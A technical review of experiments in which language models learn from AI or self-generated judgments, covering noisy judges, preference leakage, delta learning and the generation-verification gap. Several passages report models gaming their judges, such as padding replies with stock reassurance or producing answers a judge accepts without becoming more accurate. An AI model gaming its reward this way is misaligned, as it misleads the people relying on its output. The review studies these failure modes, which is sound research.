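Everything on the right except $J$ and the minus sign is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction of learning. A judge that approves 70% of good answers and 45% of bad ones has a $J$ of 0.25. Training with this judge is slower than with a perfect one but, in theory, reaches the same result. If the judge approves bad answers more often than good ones, $J$ is negative and training makes the model worse. Rad and colleagues saw the same reversal when they used artificially corrupted rewards to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python code.

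*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also added random errors to the rewards in a task scored by unit tests. With 5% of good answers rejected and 5% of bad ones approved, the best average score during training was 0.892. When both error rates were 40%, it was still 0.851. Most of these figures come from a single run, and reporting each run's best score probably makes the noisy runs look slightly better than they should.

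### When the errors don't cancel

These calculations assume that the judge's errors don't depend on the answers. On a dataset where people prefer the longer answer 63% of the time, a judge that always picks the longer one agrees with people about as often as PaLM 2 XS does, but the reward model learns only to prefer length. More data makes this worse, because every new label confirms the pattern. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) likewise argues that networks tolerate a lot of random error from human raters, but that ordinary training doesn't remove an error that always pushes in one direction.

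Even random labeling errors can bias a reward model. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes reward models trained with up to half of their labels swapped. When half are swapped, the labels contain no information about which answer is better, yet the correlation between the models' scores and answer length rose to 0.39, from 0.16 with clean labels.

Asking the same judge about the same pair again doesn't help much, because it may repeat its mistake. Lee and colleagues sampled 16 rationales from PaLM 2 L for each pair and averaged the verdicts. Agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on the amount of randomness in the sampling. Using 16 samples instead of 4 made almost no difference.

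A judge can also be useful at first and harmful later. Suppose it approves 70% of good answers, 90% of confident wrong answers and 20% of other wrong answers. If one wrong answer in five is confident, it approves 34% of wrong answers overall, so $J$ is 0.36 and the model improves. But training first removes the wrong answers that the judge usually rejects. Once nearly all the remaining wrong answers are confident, the judge approves about 90% of them, $J$ falls to −0.2, and wrong answers start to replace good ones. In Zhou's experiment on school mathematics, the judge approved more and more answers but no more of them were correct, which looks like an extreme case of this.

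Bai and colleagues saw a milder version of this. When they trained for too long, the assistant became overly harsh or added stock reassurance to most of its answers to provocative prompts, telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Such reassurance may improve a few answers, but the reward model evidently scored almost any answer higher for including it.

### Do better labels produce a better model?

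Lee and colleagues compared two prompts for having PaLM 2 L judge summaries. The model agreed with people 76.1% of the time when simply asked for the better summary, and 78.0% when given detailed criteria and asked for its reasoning. Raters preferred summaries from the model trained on the more accurate labels 59% of the time, or 55% at equal length.

This result is hard to reconcile with the success of the same-size judge. Two extra points of agreement raised the win rate against the SFT model by four points, from 63% to 67%, but using PaLM 2 L instead of PaLM 2 XS as the judge raised it by only three points, despite a 15-point advantage in agreement.

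Chance may explain part of this. The detailed prompt appears to be the one behind the 71% in the main experiment, but it produced 67% in this test, so differences of three or four points could come from the evaluation or the training run. Agreement with people is also an incomplete measure of a judge's usefulness. The reward model trained on the detailed prompt's labels matched human preferences less often than the other one (74.2% against 77.9%) but still led to better summaries, possibly because the kinds of mistakes a judge makes matter more than the number.

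### Why the same-checkpoint result is the cleaner test

Neither of the small-judge experiments took place without outside support:

| Support | Same-size judge (summaries, reward model) | Same checkpoint (helpful dialogue, direct scores) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning of the judge | Yes | Yes |
| Judge trained differently from the trainee | Yes | No |
| Prompts | Reddit posts written by people | Conversations between people and an AI assistant |
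| Answer pairs from a preference dataset | Yes | No |
| Instruction for the judge | Chosen by agreement with human labels | A short request for a score from 1 to 10 |
| Choice of final checkpoint | Another model's verdicts and a check by people | Another model's verdicts and a check by people |

In the summary experiment, the judge had broader instruction tuning than the trainee, so some of the gain could come from distillation. The answer pairs may also have helped, because they often came from models other than PaLM 2 XS, and the reward model could therefore learn from summaries better than any the trainee would have written.

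In helpful dialogue, the judge was the starting checkpoint, and it scored only answers that the model in training had written. The gain therefore couldn't come from a better writer's answers or from what another judge had learned. Evidently a model can improve by learning from its own scores, at least on this task. The 66% was no worse than the results with human labels or the larger judge, although the comparison is not exact because those runs also used a reward model.

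The model still had substantial support. Instruction tuning gave the checkpoint its ability to both answer and judge. The training conversations included earlier replies from Anthropic's models, which may have shown the model what a good reply looks like. To choose the final version, the researchers had an unnamed language model compare four candidate checkpoints with the SFT model, and looked through about a dozen examples themselves. Choosing among checkpoints is unlikely to have produced a gain of this size on its own, but it could have hidden a run that had started to go wrong.

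### Small open models

*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) repeated Constitutional AI on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The model criticised and revised its own answers, but GPT-4o chose the winning answers for the preference training, and the model had first learned to follow instructions from a dataset of GPT-4 answers. So the paper isn't a test of same-size feedback, though it is sometimes relevant to claims that small models can't improve themselves.

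Attempts to draw out harmful answers succeeded 42% of the time, down from 71%, but the MT-Bench score also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46. The final model tended to repeat its closing sentences over and over. Zhang traced this to repeated emojis in the revised answers and suggested that self-improvement might only emerge in larger models. Testing one model size can't establish that, and simple filtering could probably have fixed the emoji problem.

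Yin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data*, came much closer to removing outside feedback. They gave the model a description of a person, taken from a collection built from web data, and had it write a question that person might ask. The same model then wrote two answers and chose the better one. They trained it on 60,000 of these pairs with SimPO, a method similar to DPO but without a frozen reference model.

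On length-controlled AlpacaEval, Gemma-2-9B-it rose from 51.1% to 69.2% and Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 22.9% to 33.3%. Their averages on six tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, which suggests the training affected how they answered more than what they could do. Other models did all the scoring, and the gain depended on which model scored the answers. Gemma gained 18 points when GPT-4 Turbo compared the answers but only 4 when Llama-3.3-70B did.

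Yin and colleagues also swapped the judges in smaller runs with 10,000 pairs. Gemma rose from 56.5% to 70.3% when it judged the answers itself, but only to 58.4% when Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model of nearly the same size, judged the same kind of answers. With GPT-4o as the judge, Gemma reached 63.4%, so a stronger general model was not necessarily a better judge here either.

In this setup, random verdicts cut Gemma's plain win rate from 39.3% to 8.8%, although the simple theory predicts no systematic change when labels contain no information. Without a frozen reference model to constrain it, the model can apparently still drift a long way when trained on randomly labeled pairs.

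*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) allows the judge to be a frozen copy of the model, a copy that is updated during training, a different model or a group of models. It also points out that researchers had not systematically compared an earlier frozen-copy method with training on known correct answers.

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) measured how much of the benefit of a stronger judge a model can get by grading its own work. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in AI alignment research. Training on grades from a stronger Claude model raised the stories' scores by 39 points and the plans' scores by 18, as judged by that same stronger model. When the models trained on their own grades instead, the stories improved by about 3 points (8% of the gain with the stronger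 judge) and the plans by about 7 (39%).

These are best-case figures, because Ye and Benton used the stronger model to check progress every 50 to 100 steps and kept the last checkpoint before the scores declined. The scores rose at first and then fell within a few hundred steps, much as they would with a judge that approves confident mistakes. The models' own grades did not show the decline. Fine-tuning the judge on the stronger model's written assessments recovered 80% to 100% of the full gain, so the problem was the judge rather than the writer's ability to learn.

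The contrast with PaLM 2 XS may come from the models' starting points. PaLM 2 XS had not been through reinforcement learning, so even a crude judge could identify easy improvements. Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 had already been through their developers' full post-training, and judging a short story or a research plan is harder than noticing that a reply is unhelpful. Each of Ye and Benton's figures comes from only one or two runs, but they make it doubtful that the result on helpful dialogue carries over to harder tasks.

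## Controlled experiments that change the teacher or the judge

During a self-improvement run, a model usually learns from new prompts, new answers and new verdicts, so you can't tell from the total gain which of them helped. Experiments that change only one of these, as Ye and Benton's did by changing the judge, test its effect more directly. Other experiments also vary the teacher, and their results seem at first to conflict on how much a strong teacher helps.

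### Strong answers or strong feedback

Sharma and colleagues noticed that researchers usually trained open models first on GPT-3.5's answers and then on GPT-4's preferences. The second step seemed to help a great deal, but it also brought in a better model, so the improvement might have had little to do with feedback itself.

To find out, they took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT. It already contained GPT-3.5's answers, and the researchers had GPT-4 and Claude answer the same prompts, which gave them three possible teachers. They then trained base models from several families, including Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek. One version of each learned from a teacher's answers to all the prompts, with no feedback. The other went through a feedback stage:

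1. The model learns from the teacher's answers to 10% of the prompts.
2. It answers the remaining prompts, and the researchers pair each of its answers with the teacher's.
3. GPT-4 or Claude, acting as judge (the paper calls it the critic), picks the better answer in each pair.
4. DPO trains the model on these pairs.

The first step used only 10% of the prompts because Llama 7B improved quickly with the first few thousand answers and very little after that.

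With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, feedback from either critic could add more than ten percentage points to the AlpacaEval win rate, though Llama 7B gained much less from GPT-4's feedback. But SFT on the critic's own answers did as well or better for every base model. When the critic was also the teacher, the feedback stage added little or nothing. With Claude in both roles, Llama 7B ended up worse than the version fine-tuned on Claude's answers to all the prompts.

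So training on GPT-4's answers gave most of the gain that seemed to come from its preferences. A large reported gain from AI feedback may therefore reflect how much better the critic is than the teacher. The experiment doesn't rule out a model learning from its own verdicts, because every critic tested was far stronger than the model being trained.

### The swapped preferences and the bandit

Llama 7B's small gain could have had two causes. Its answers might have been too poor to make informative pairs, or the model itself might have been bad at learning from preferences. Sharma and colleagues tested this by training Llama on the pairs made with Mistral's answers, and Mistral on Llama's. These are the resulting win rates:

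| Trained model | Pairs with Llama 7B's answers | Pairs with Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Switching to Mistral's answers added 2.6 points for either model. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so this gain could be chance. Training Mistral instead of Llama changed the result by 23.5 points. Pretraining evidently mattered far more than whose answers were in the pairs, although switching the answers presumably left the teacher's half of each pair unchanged.

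The researchers also built a toy problem, a bandit, in which a program repeatedly chooses one of 100 actions and each action has a fixed reward. The teacher's choices centre on the 80th percentile of reward and the student's on the 40th. One version of the student imitates 500,000 of the teacher's choices. The other gets perfectly accurate preferences on 500,000 pairs of its own choices. Those preferences go into a reward model $r$, and the student's new probabilities are

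$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_s(a)\,\exp\bigl(r(a)/\beta\bigr)$$

- $\pi_s(a)$ is the probability with which the original student chooses action $a$.
- $\beta$ is 0.1, and a smaller value lets the student move further from its old habits.

The imitator earns a higher reward on average. The student trained on feedback improves, but it started with almost no very good actions to compare, and preferences can only favour actions in the data. A smaller $\beta$ would push it further, but it would then depend on the reward model's estimates for actions it had rarely tried. If its own choices had included some above the 80th percentile, it could have surpassed the teacher through feedback.

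The bandit describes two-answer self-rewarding well, where both answers come from the student. It fits the ShareGPT experiments less well because each pair included a teacher's answer. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, it probably preferred its own excellent answer to the small model's nearly every time. The pairs would then resemble SPIN's, in which the reference answer is always preferred, and the critic's verdicts would add almost no information. Sharma and colleagues used such pairs because they produced better models than pairs of student answers did. That was fair to the feedback method, but it makes the result harder to apply to a model that learns only from its own attempts.

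The pairs were also fixed before DPO began, so this experiment didn't test whether judging the model's newer answers in each round, as a self-rewarding loop does, would have helped.

Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their conclusion to human feedback. People may prefer a detailed answer when they see one, even if they wouldn't bother to write one themselves. In that case, human feedback would be better than human demonstrations for much the same reason that GPT-4's preferences were better than GPT-3.5's answers.

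### A judge with 125 million parameters

Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, tried the opposite extreme, a judge much smaller than the student. They used about 100,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose between two replies from an AI assistant, and split the pairs into two parts. They trained the judge, OPT-125M, a model Meta released in 2022, on the human labels in the first part, then used it to label the second. They trained one set of students on the judge's labels and an identical set on the original human labels for the same pairs.

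A separate reward model scored the results. The student OPT-1.3B scored 4.84 with the small judge's labels and 4.63 with human labels. Across five random splits of the data, the averages were 4.81 and 4.67, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14, so the two sources of labels were about equally good. Results were similar for students of up to 13 billion parameters. When GPT-4 compared answers from five pairs of students, neither source of labels was clearly better.

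The judge's size hardly mattered either. OPT-1.3B, which is the same size as the student, and Llama-3-8B did about as well as OPT-125M after the same training. GPT-4 did slightly worse, but it was only prompted, while the others were trained on thousands of human choices from the same dataset. In this experiment, learning those human preferences evidently helped more than general ability.

Some human labelling was therefore essential, but the students did nearly as well when people had labelled only one sixteenth of the data, or roughly 6,000 pairs.

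The students also had help from a stronger model, because they learned from replies in HH-RLHF, which Anthropic's assistants wrote. Tao and Li fine-tuned each student on the judge's preferred replies before starting DPO. On the reward model's scale, those replies averaged 5.63 and even the rejected ones averaged 4.39, while OPT-1.3B scored about 2.2 before training. Training raised its score to 4.84, which is a large improvement but still below the average for the preferred replies.

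This also explains a surprising result. The small judge agreed with people on only 60.6% of pairs, and Tao and Li trained one student solely on the pairs where the two disagreed. Its score still rose from about 2.2 to 4.01. A student can improve a lot by imitating either of two replies that are both much better than its own, so this rise is poor evidence that the judge was right and the people were wrong. The reward model agreed with the judge in 44.3% of the disagreements and with the people in the majority.

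### What a judge brings to the task

Other reinforcement learning experiments have changed only the judge, and they also suggest that a judge's size is a poor guide to how well it trains a model. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used different judges to train the same Qwen3-4B base model to answer science questions. The model's score rose from 0.232 to 0.643 with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge and to 0.594 with an 8-billion-parameter one. The smaller judge used a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input and must be trained on labelled examples. The larger one gave its verdicts in words.

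*QUBRIC* (2026) reports similar results from a 32-billion-parameter judge, a 235-billion-parameter one and a proprietary model. All three applied the same ready-made rubrics, which list the points a good answer should cover. A judge with a rubric needs less knowledge of its own because whoever wrote the rubric has already supplied some of it.

Ye and Benton also tried rubrics with the same model as trainee and judge. When Qwen3-8B graded its own stories, using rubrics that the stronger Claude model wrote and then revised during training raised the share of the full gain recovered from 8% to as much as 35%. When Claude Haiku 4.5 graded its own research plans, such rubrics were no better than the ordinary grading prompt.

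A better judge still does not guarantee progress. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found that in small-scale training on school mathematics, judges of various sizes accepted more and more answers while the models' accuracy on new problems did not detectably improve.

### Learning from two weak models

Tao and Li weakened the judge but kept good answers. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, weakened both the judge and the answers. They propose that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if neither is better than what it would write itself.

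In a toy experiment, DPO taught Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to use more or fewer bold headings, but the training data didn't indicate how many to use. The model normally averaged 5.9 headings per answer. After SFT on answers with three headings, it averaged 4.4, as one would expect from imitation. After DPO on pairs in which three headings were preferred to two, it averaged 81.1 and made nearly every word a heading. With the preference reversed, it averaged 1.1.

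For real training they began with Tülu 3, an open set of models and training data from the Allen Institute for AI. Tülu 3's developers had used strong models, some with over 70 billion parameters, to answer 271,000 prompts, and had GPT-4o score the answers at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting checkpoint, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. A single small model wrote all the winning answers and its next-smallest sibling wrote all the losing ones, so they needed no judge. These are average scores on eleven tests:

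| Source of the pairs | Score of the model that wrote the winning answers | Tülu's score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's original pairs | Several strong models | 63.0 |

The best weak pairs did as well as the original ones. When GPT-4o relabelled these weak pairs, 80.5% of its labels matched the rule that the bigger model wins. Training on its labels gave an average of 62.9, so using a strong judge did not improve the average. The recipe also worked on another checkpoint, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which rose from 50.0 to 55.0, while training on its developers' own pairs gave 54.8.

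Qwen 2.5 3B was about level with Tülu-3-8B-SFT on average, but despite its smaller size it was the stronger teacher on seven of the eleven tests, including the MATH benchmark, where it scored 63.1 against Tülu's 31.2. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen is a better example of a weak teacher, since it was ahead of Tülu only on MATH. Tülu's largest gain from the 1.5-billion-parameter model's pairs was on MATH, but Tülu also improved from 76.0 to 79.8 on school mathematics, where that model scored only 66.2.

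### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for a simple classifier, in which a list of numbers $\theta$ determines every decision. The student learns to prefer the better teacher's labels to the worse teacher's. On average, each training step moves it in the direction

$$\theta_c - \theta_r = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)\,\theta^* + (e_c - e_r)$$

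- $\theta^*$ is the perfect classifier.
- $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the better and the worse teacher, all three scaled to length 1.
- $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely each teacher points towards $\theta^*$, with 1 for a perfect match.
- $e_c$ and $e_r$ are the teachers' errors, the parts of each that are perpendicular to $\theta^*$.

The first term points towards the perfect classifier whenever one teacher is better than the other, however bad both are. The second can do harm if it lines up with the student's existing mistakes, but it rarely does when there are thousands of dimensions, because two random directions are then almost always close to perpendicular. For a student that is right 80% of the time and teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

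Language models don't make random errors, however. Two models from one family have consistent habits, and the larger may differ from the smaller in ways unrelated to quality. Training can also do harm when the difference in quality is real. When Geng and colleagues paired answers from Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model with answers from its 14- or 32-billion-parameter model, training on the pairs made Tülu worse. They suspect that DPO taught Tülu to avoid the rejected answers, which were much better than its own.

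### What Tülu had already learned

Geng and colleagues removed strong models only from the preference stage. They note that Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already learned from answers written by people or by GPT-4o. The experiment therefore shows that preference training can work without a stronger teacher after an earlier stage that used one.

Tülu gained more from DPO on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen's answers than from SFT on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen's answers. The starting model may also explain why this SFT result differs from Sharma and colleagues'. They trained base models, which had a lot to gain from imitating a strong teacher, while Tülu had already done most of that imitation.

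One of Geng and colleagues' smaller experiments is closer to self-improvement. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, so no stronger model wrote or judged the answers. Its average on eight tests rose from 63.9 to 64.3. The average fell to 63.2 when the preference was reversed, and to 62.7 with SFT on the model's own answers. The direction of the effect fits the hypothesis, but a gain of 0.4 points is very small, and the model had already been through Meta's full instruction tuning.

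### A failed replication

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) tried the recipe on other models in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* and mostly failed to get the same benefit. The clearest case is OLMo2-1B-SFT, a smaller relative of a model on which the recipe had worked. Its average score on four tests rose by 4.80 points with its developers' original pairs, which came from many models and a judge, but fell by 0.14 points on average with pairs from only two models.

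They blame the consistent habits of the two writers. Suppose a fraction $p_c$ of the larger model's answers have some feature, such as bold text, and a fraction $p_r$ of the smaller model's do. Someone who looks only at that feature, and guesses when it doesn't separate the two answers, can pick the winner with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r\rvert$$

If the larger model uses bold text in 90% of answers and the smaller one in 30%, bold text alone identifies the winner 80% of the time. DPO can then lower its loss by teaching the student to use bold text. More data from the same two models doesn't help, because it contains the same difference.

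The stylistic differences between paired models were easy to detect. Qwen3-4B wrote the longer answer in 82% of its pairs with Qwen3-0.6B. One pair of OLMo models wrote answers of similar length, but a simple classifier could still tell winning answers from losing ones fairly well on school mathematics using only their formatting. It could do so perfectly for another pair of models.

Curci and colleagues then had nine models write the answers, still without a judge of individual answers, and ranked the models by their benchmark scores. The average gain rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points for Gemma2-2B and from 0.55 to 1.45 for Qwen2-1.5B, but Mistral-7B didn't benefit. All of these results were well below those from the original data. The original data used both a judge and a different set of models to write the answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining gap was due to the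 judge.

Studies also disagree about what makes a good preference pair. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) varied the winning answer's quality and the quality gap between the two answers separately, and found that the winning answer's quality mattered more. Geng and colleagues found that this quality mattered little once the winning answers were about as good as the student's own. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) is closer to their view, because it found that on reasoning tasks the 5,000 pairs with the largest quality gaps worked about as well as the full set of 16,500.

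### Judges that favour their own students

Most of these comparisons use a model to score at least some of the results, and that model may be related to the teacher. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much such a relationship affects the scores. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, trained copies of a base model on each set of answers, and had the three teachers judge the resulting students against one another.

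The leakage score measures how much more often a judge picks its own student than the two judges do on average, as a percentage of that average. If GPT-4o picks its own student over Gemini's 60% of the time, and Gemini also picks its own 60% of the time, each student's average is 50%. Each judge is 10 points above that average, so the score is 20%. For Mistral-7B students, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%. For GPT-4o and Llama it was about zero, so the effect is common but doesn't appear for every pair of judges.

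With GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers, Li and colleagues then varied the judge's relation to the teacher and the method of training:

| Judge's relation to the teacher | Training | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | SFT on the teacher's answers | 23.6% |
| Teacher had itself learned from the judge's answers | SFT | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, similar generation | SFT | 8.9% |
| Same family, older generation | SFT | 2.8% |
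| Same model | DPO on the teacher's preferences | 5.2% |

The judges could hardly recognise their own students' answers, but a small trained classifier picked the right student out of three 82.4% of the time, so the students had clearly picked up some of their teachers' style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini, which measures disagreement between judges, fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The score doesn't show which judge is closer to what people would say.

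Outside training, judges also favor answers from their own model family. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that models ranking answers to medical questions placed their own family's answers 1.27 positions higher than other judges did. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that such comparisons must keep the answers the same and change the judge, since a family's answers may also be better.

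This matters for the ShareGPT experiments because GPT-4 scored students that had learned from GPT-4's answers. Sharma and colleagues expected their choice of evaluator to help the feedback method, which trained on that evaluator's preferences. Li and colleagues' results suggest that it helped plain SFT more, because leakage was over four times as large when students trained on a judge's answers as when they trained on its preferences. Some of the advantage of GPT-4's answers may therefore be stylistic. Geng and colleagues' averages are much less exposed to this bias, because most of their eleven tests have answers that a program can check.

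### Which results really conflict

Several of the disagreements disappear once one asks what support each experiment left in place:

| | What changed | Support that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Writer of the answers, judge | A much stronger judge or teacher in every run |
| Tao and Li | Judge | Human labels and Anthropic's assistants' replies |
| Geng and colleagues | Writers of the pairs, judge | Earlier training on human or GPT-4o answers |
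| Ye and Benton | Judge | Developers' full post-training, and a stronger model to decide when to stop |

Sharma and colleagues tested whether strong feedback adds anything to strong answers, while Geng and colleagues tested whether weak pairs can improve a model already trained on strong answers. Because these are different questions, both findings can be right. Tao and Li's success with a tiny judge is also compatible with Qwen3-8B's poor results as its own judge. Unlike Qwen3-8B, the tiny judge had been trained on human choices, and its students were raw base models.

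Geng and colleagues and Curci and colleagues got opposite results on two sizes of the same OLMo 2 model. Both used answers from two models, labelled the larger model's answer as the preferred one, and trained with DPO. But the prompts, the models that wrote the answers and the training settings also differed, so the size of the trained model may not explain the conflict. Training both checkpoints on both sets of pairs would help narrow down the cause. A harder test of delta learning would start from a checkpoint that had learned only from human-written answers, to rule out earlier help from a stronger model.

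## Theory and measurement of what a model can learn from its own judgments

In several of the experiments so far, a model improved after training on its own answers, selected using its own judgments. The model received no new information about the world, so it isn't obvious where the improvement came from. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, note that this seems to conflict with the data-processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that processing a signal can't add information about its source. For example, a model whose training data didn't include the score of a football match can't learn it by grading its own guesses.

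One explanation is that a model can contain knowledge that is hard to extract, and that self-improvement makes it easier to extract. Suppose a prompt asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633. Finding 89 and 97 takes many attempts, but checking them takes one multiplication. A model that guesses right once in fifty tries can identify the right guess by multiplying and, after training on it, will give that answer straight away. The gain came from the computation used to guess and check, since the number 8,633 already determined the answer.

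A model can improve by learning from its own judgments only if it sometimes writes good answers and can tell good answers from bad ones better than chance. Researchers can measure both abilities.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much better a model's answers become when a judge throws some of them out. They call the judge a verifier and the improvement the generation-verification gap:

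$$\text{gap}(f, g) = A(f_g) - A(f)$$

- $f$ is the model that writes the answers and $g$ is the judge. In self-improvement they are the same model.
- $A(f)$ is the average quality of the answers, such as the share that are correct.
- $f_g$ stands for the answers of $f$ that remain after $g$ has filtered them.

Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right, and the judge accepts 80% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 32 right ones and 30 wrong ones, so 51.6% of the accepted answers are right and the gap is 11.6 percentage points. A better judge that accepts 95% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones would accept 38 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so 86.4% of the accepted answers would be right and the gap would be 46.4 points.

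The gap depends on the ratio of the judge's acceptance rate for right answers to its acceptance rate for wrong ones. Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is right by this ratio, which is 1.6 for the weaker judge and 9.5 for the better one. If a judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, the ratio is 1 and there is no gap, however few answers it accepts.

A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point. To compare strong and weak models, Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the room left for improvement:

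$$\text{gap}_{\text{rel}}(f, g) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{A_x(f_g) - A_x(f)}{1 - A_x(f)}\right]$$

Here $A_x$ is the average quality on prompt $x$, where the highest possible score is 1, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over prompts. If every prompt were like the example, the weaker judge would have a relative gap of 19% and the better judge 77%.

Researchers can measure both gaps before any training, which separates the judge's contribution from other effects of training, such as longer answers. Training must then teach the model to write answers like those in the filtered set.

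### Small gains on school mathematics

Song and colleagues used only base models in their main experiments, to keep the effects of instruction tuning out of the results. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Using base models also removes the most common way a stronger teacher shapes a starting checkpoint. The experiments still needed some human help, because people wrote the judging instructions and each prompt contained four worked examples.

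Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged them in several ways. The simplest method compared the probabilities of the words "Correct" and "Incorrect". In another, the model wrote a short justification followed by a score from 1 to 10 or a plain verdict. The researchers also ran knockout tournaments between pairs of answers.

These are the results for the Qwen-1.5 family on the GSM8K school mathematics problems, keeping answers that scored at least 8 out of 10:

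| Parameters | Accuracy before filtering | Gap, in points | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | 0.0 | −0.1% |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 1.0 | 3.1% |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | 2.1 | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 1.8 | 5.5% |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.7 | 8.0% |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 1.8 | 8.4% |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 2.5 | 15.0% |

The absolute gap hardly changes above 4 billion parameters, but Song and colleagues report that the relative gap rises steadily with pretraining compute, perhaps in proportion to its logarithm. The 7-billion-parameter model is an exception to this otherwise clear trend. The trend was much less reliable for instruction-tuned models. It was missing in the Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2.5 chat models, and the three Llama-2 chat models that did show it are too few to establish much.

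All of these gaps are far smaller than the 11.6 points in the worked example. No single kind of judgment raised any model's accuracy on GSM8K by as much as 8 points. Different kinds of judgment often disagreed, so keeping only the answers that passed all of them sometimes helped. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5, this raised the gap from 7.5 points with the best single kind of judgment to 9.1 points.

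Song and colleagues conclude that small models can't improve themselves, because they lack the basic reasoning and instruction following that judging requires. This is true of the smallest Qwen-1.5, which gained almost nothing with any method, but the results for two other small models are less clear-cut. Llama-2 7B gained 2.3 points when the researchers kept the 30% of answers with the highest probability of "Correct", and the smallest Qwen-2 gained 4.6.

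With a fixed cut-off of 0.8 instead, the smallest Qwen-2 lost 6.6 points. A developer without the correct answers wouldn't know which rule to use. The researchers had the answers and reported results at the best thresholds, so their gaps may be somewhat larger than a model working alone would achieve. But the best thresholds were similar across models, which suggests that a developer could set one on a small model and reuse it on a large one.

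### Trivia and Sudoku

Self-judgment should help most when checking an answer is easier than finding it. Trivia questions usually lack this advantage, since a model that doesn't know who won an election has little to check its guess against. On 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a trivia benchmark, no model gained as much as one point from filtering its answers by its own judgments, and some lost up to 2.3 points. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% of the questions correctly, so there was plenty of room to improve.

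Sudoku is the opposite case, because solving a large puzzle can take an enormous search, while checking a solution only requires looking for repeated numbers. Song and colleagues expected self-improvement to work well on Sudoku and tested it with 288 small puzzles on a 4×4 grid. Filtering raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 from 8.8% to 25.8%, a much larger relative improvement than in mathematics. Llama 3.1 70B rose from 1.7% to 7.2%. Nearly all the smaller models, and two of the other 70-billion-parameter models, gained nothing.

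The researchers suspect that the models had seen many worked checks of mathematics in pretraining but few of Sudoku. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would no doubt do better on such small puzzles. The result still shows that a model may not have learned to check answers to a task, even when they are easy to check in principle. If the researchers are right, the knowledge a base model needs to judge its own answers successfully most likely came from text that people wrote.

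### Why the gains stop after a few rounds

Song and colleagues then trained four Qwen-1.5 models on their own filtered answers and repeated the process. On GSM8K the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly for the 72-billion-parameter model as for the 7-billion one. Replacing fine-tuning with a form of preference training made little difference. On the harder MATH benchmark, the gains stopped after about four rounds.

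In the worked example, suppose the judge always gives the same answer the same verdict, and training teaches the model to write only answers that the judge accepts. The judge will then accept all the new answers, including the wrong ones, so the ratio between its acceptance rates will be 1 and another round of filtering will change nothing. In practice, verdicts vary and training is imperfect, which is presumably why the gains last for more than one round. With the simple "Correct" or "Incorrect" judgment, the gains were almost gone after the first round.

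The models' answers also became less varied. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ answers is right. A model that answers a question correctly 10% of the time will almost certainly be right at least once in 50 attempts, but if training makes it settle on a wrong answer, all 50 will fail. In these experiments pass@k rose for small $k$ and fell for large $k$, so the models became more reliable on a typical attempt but lost some rare correct answers.

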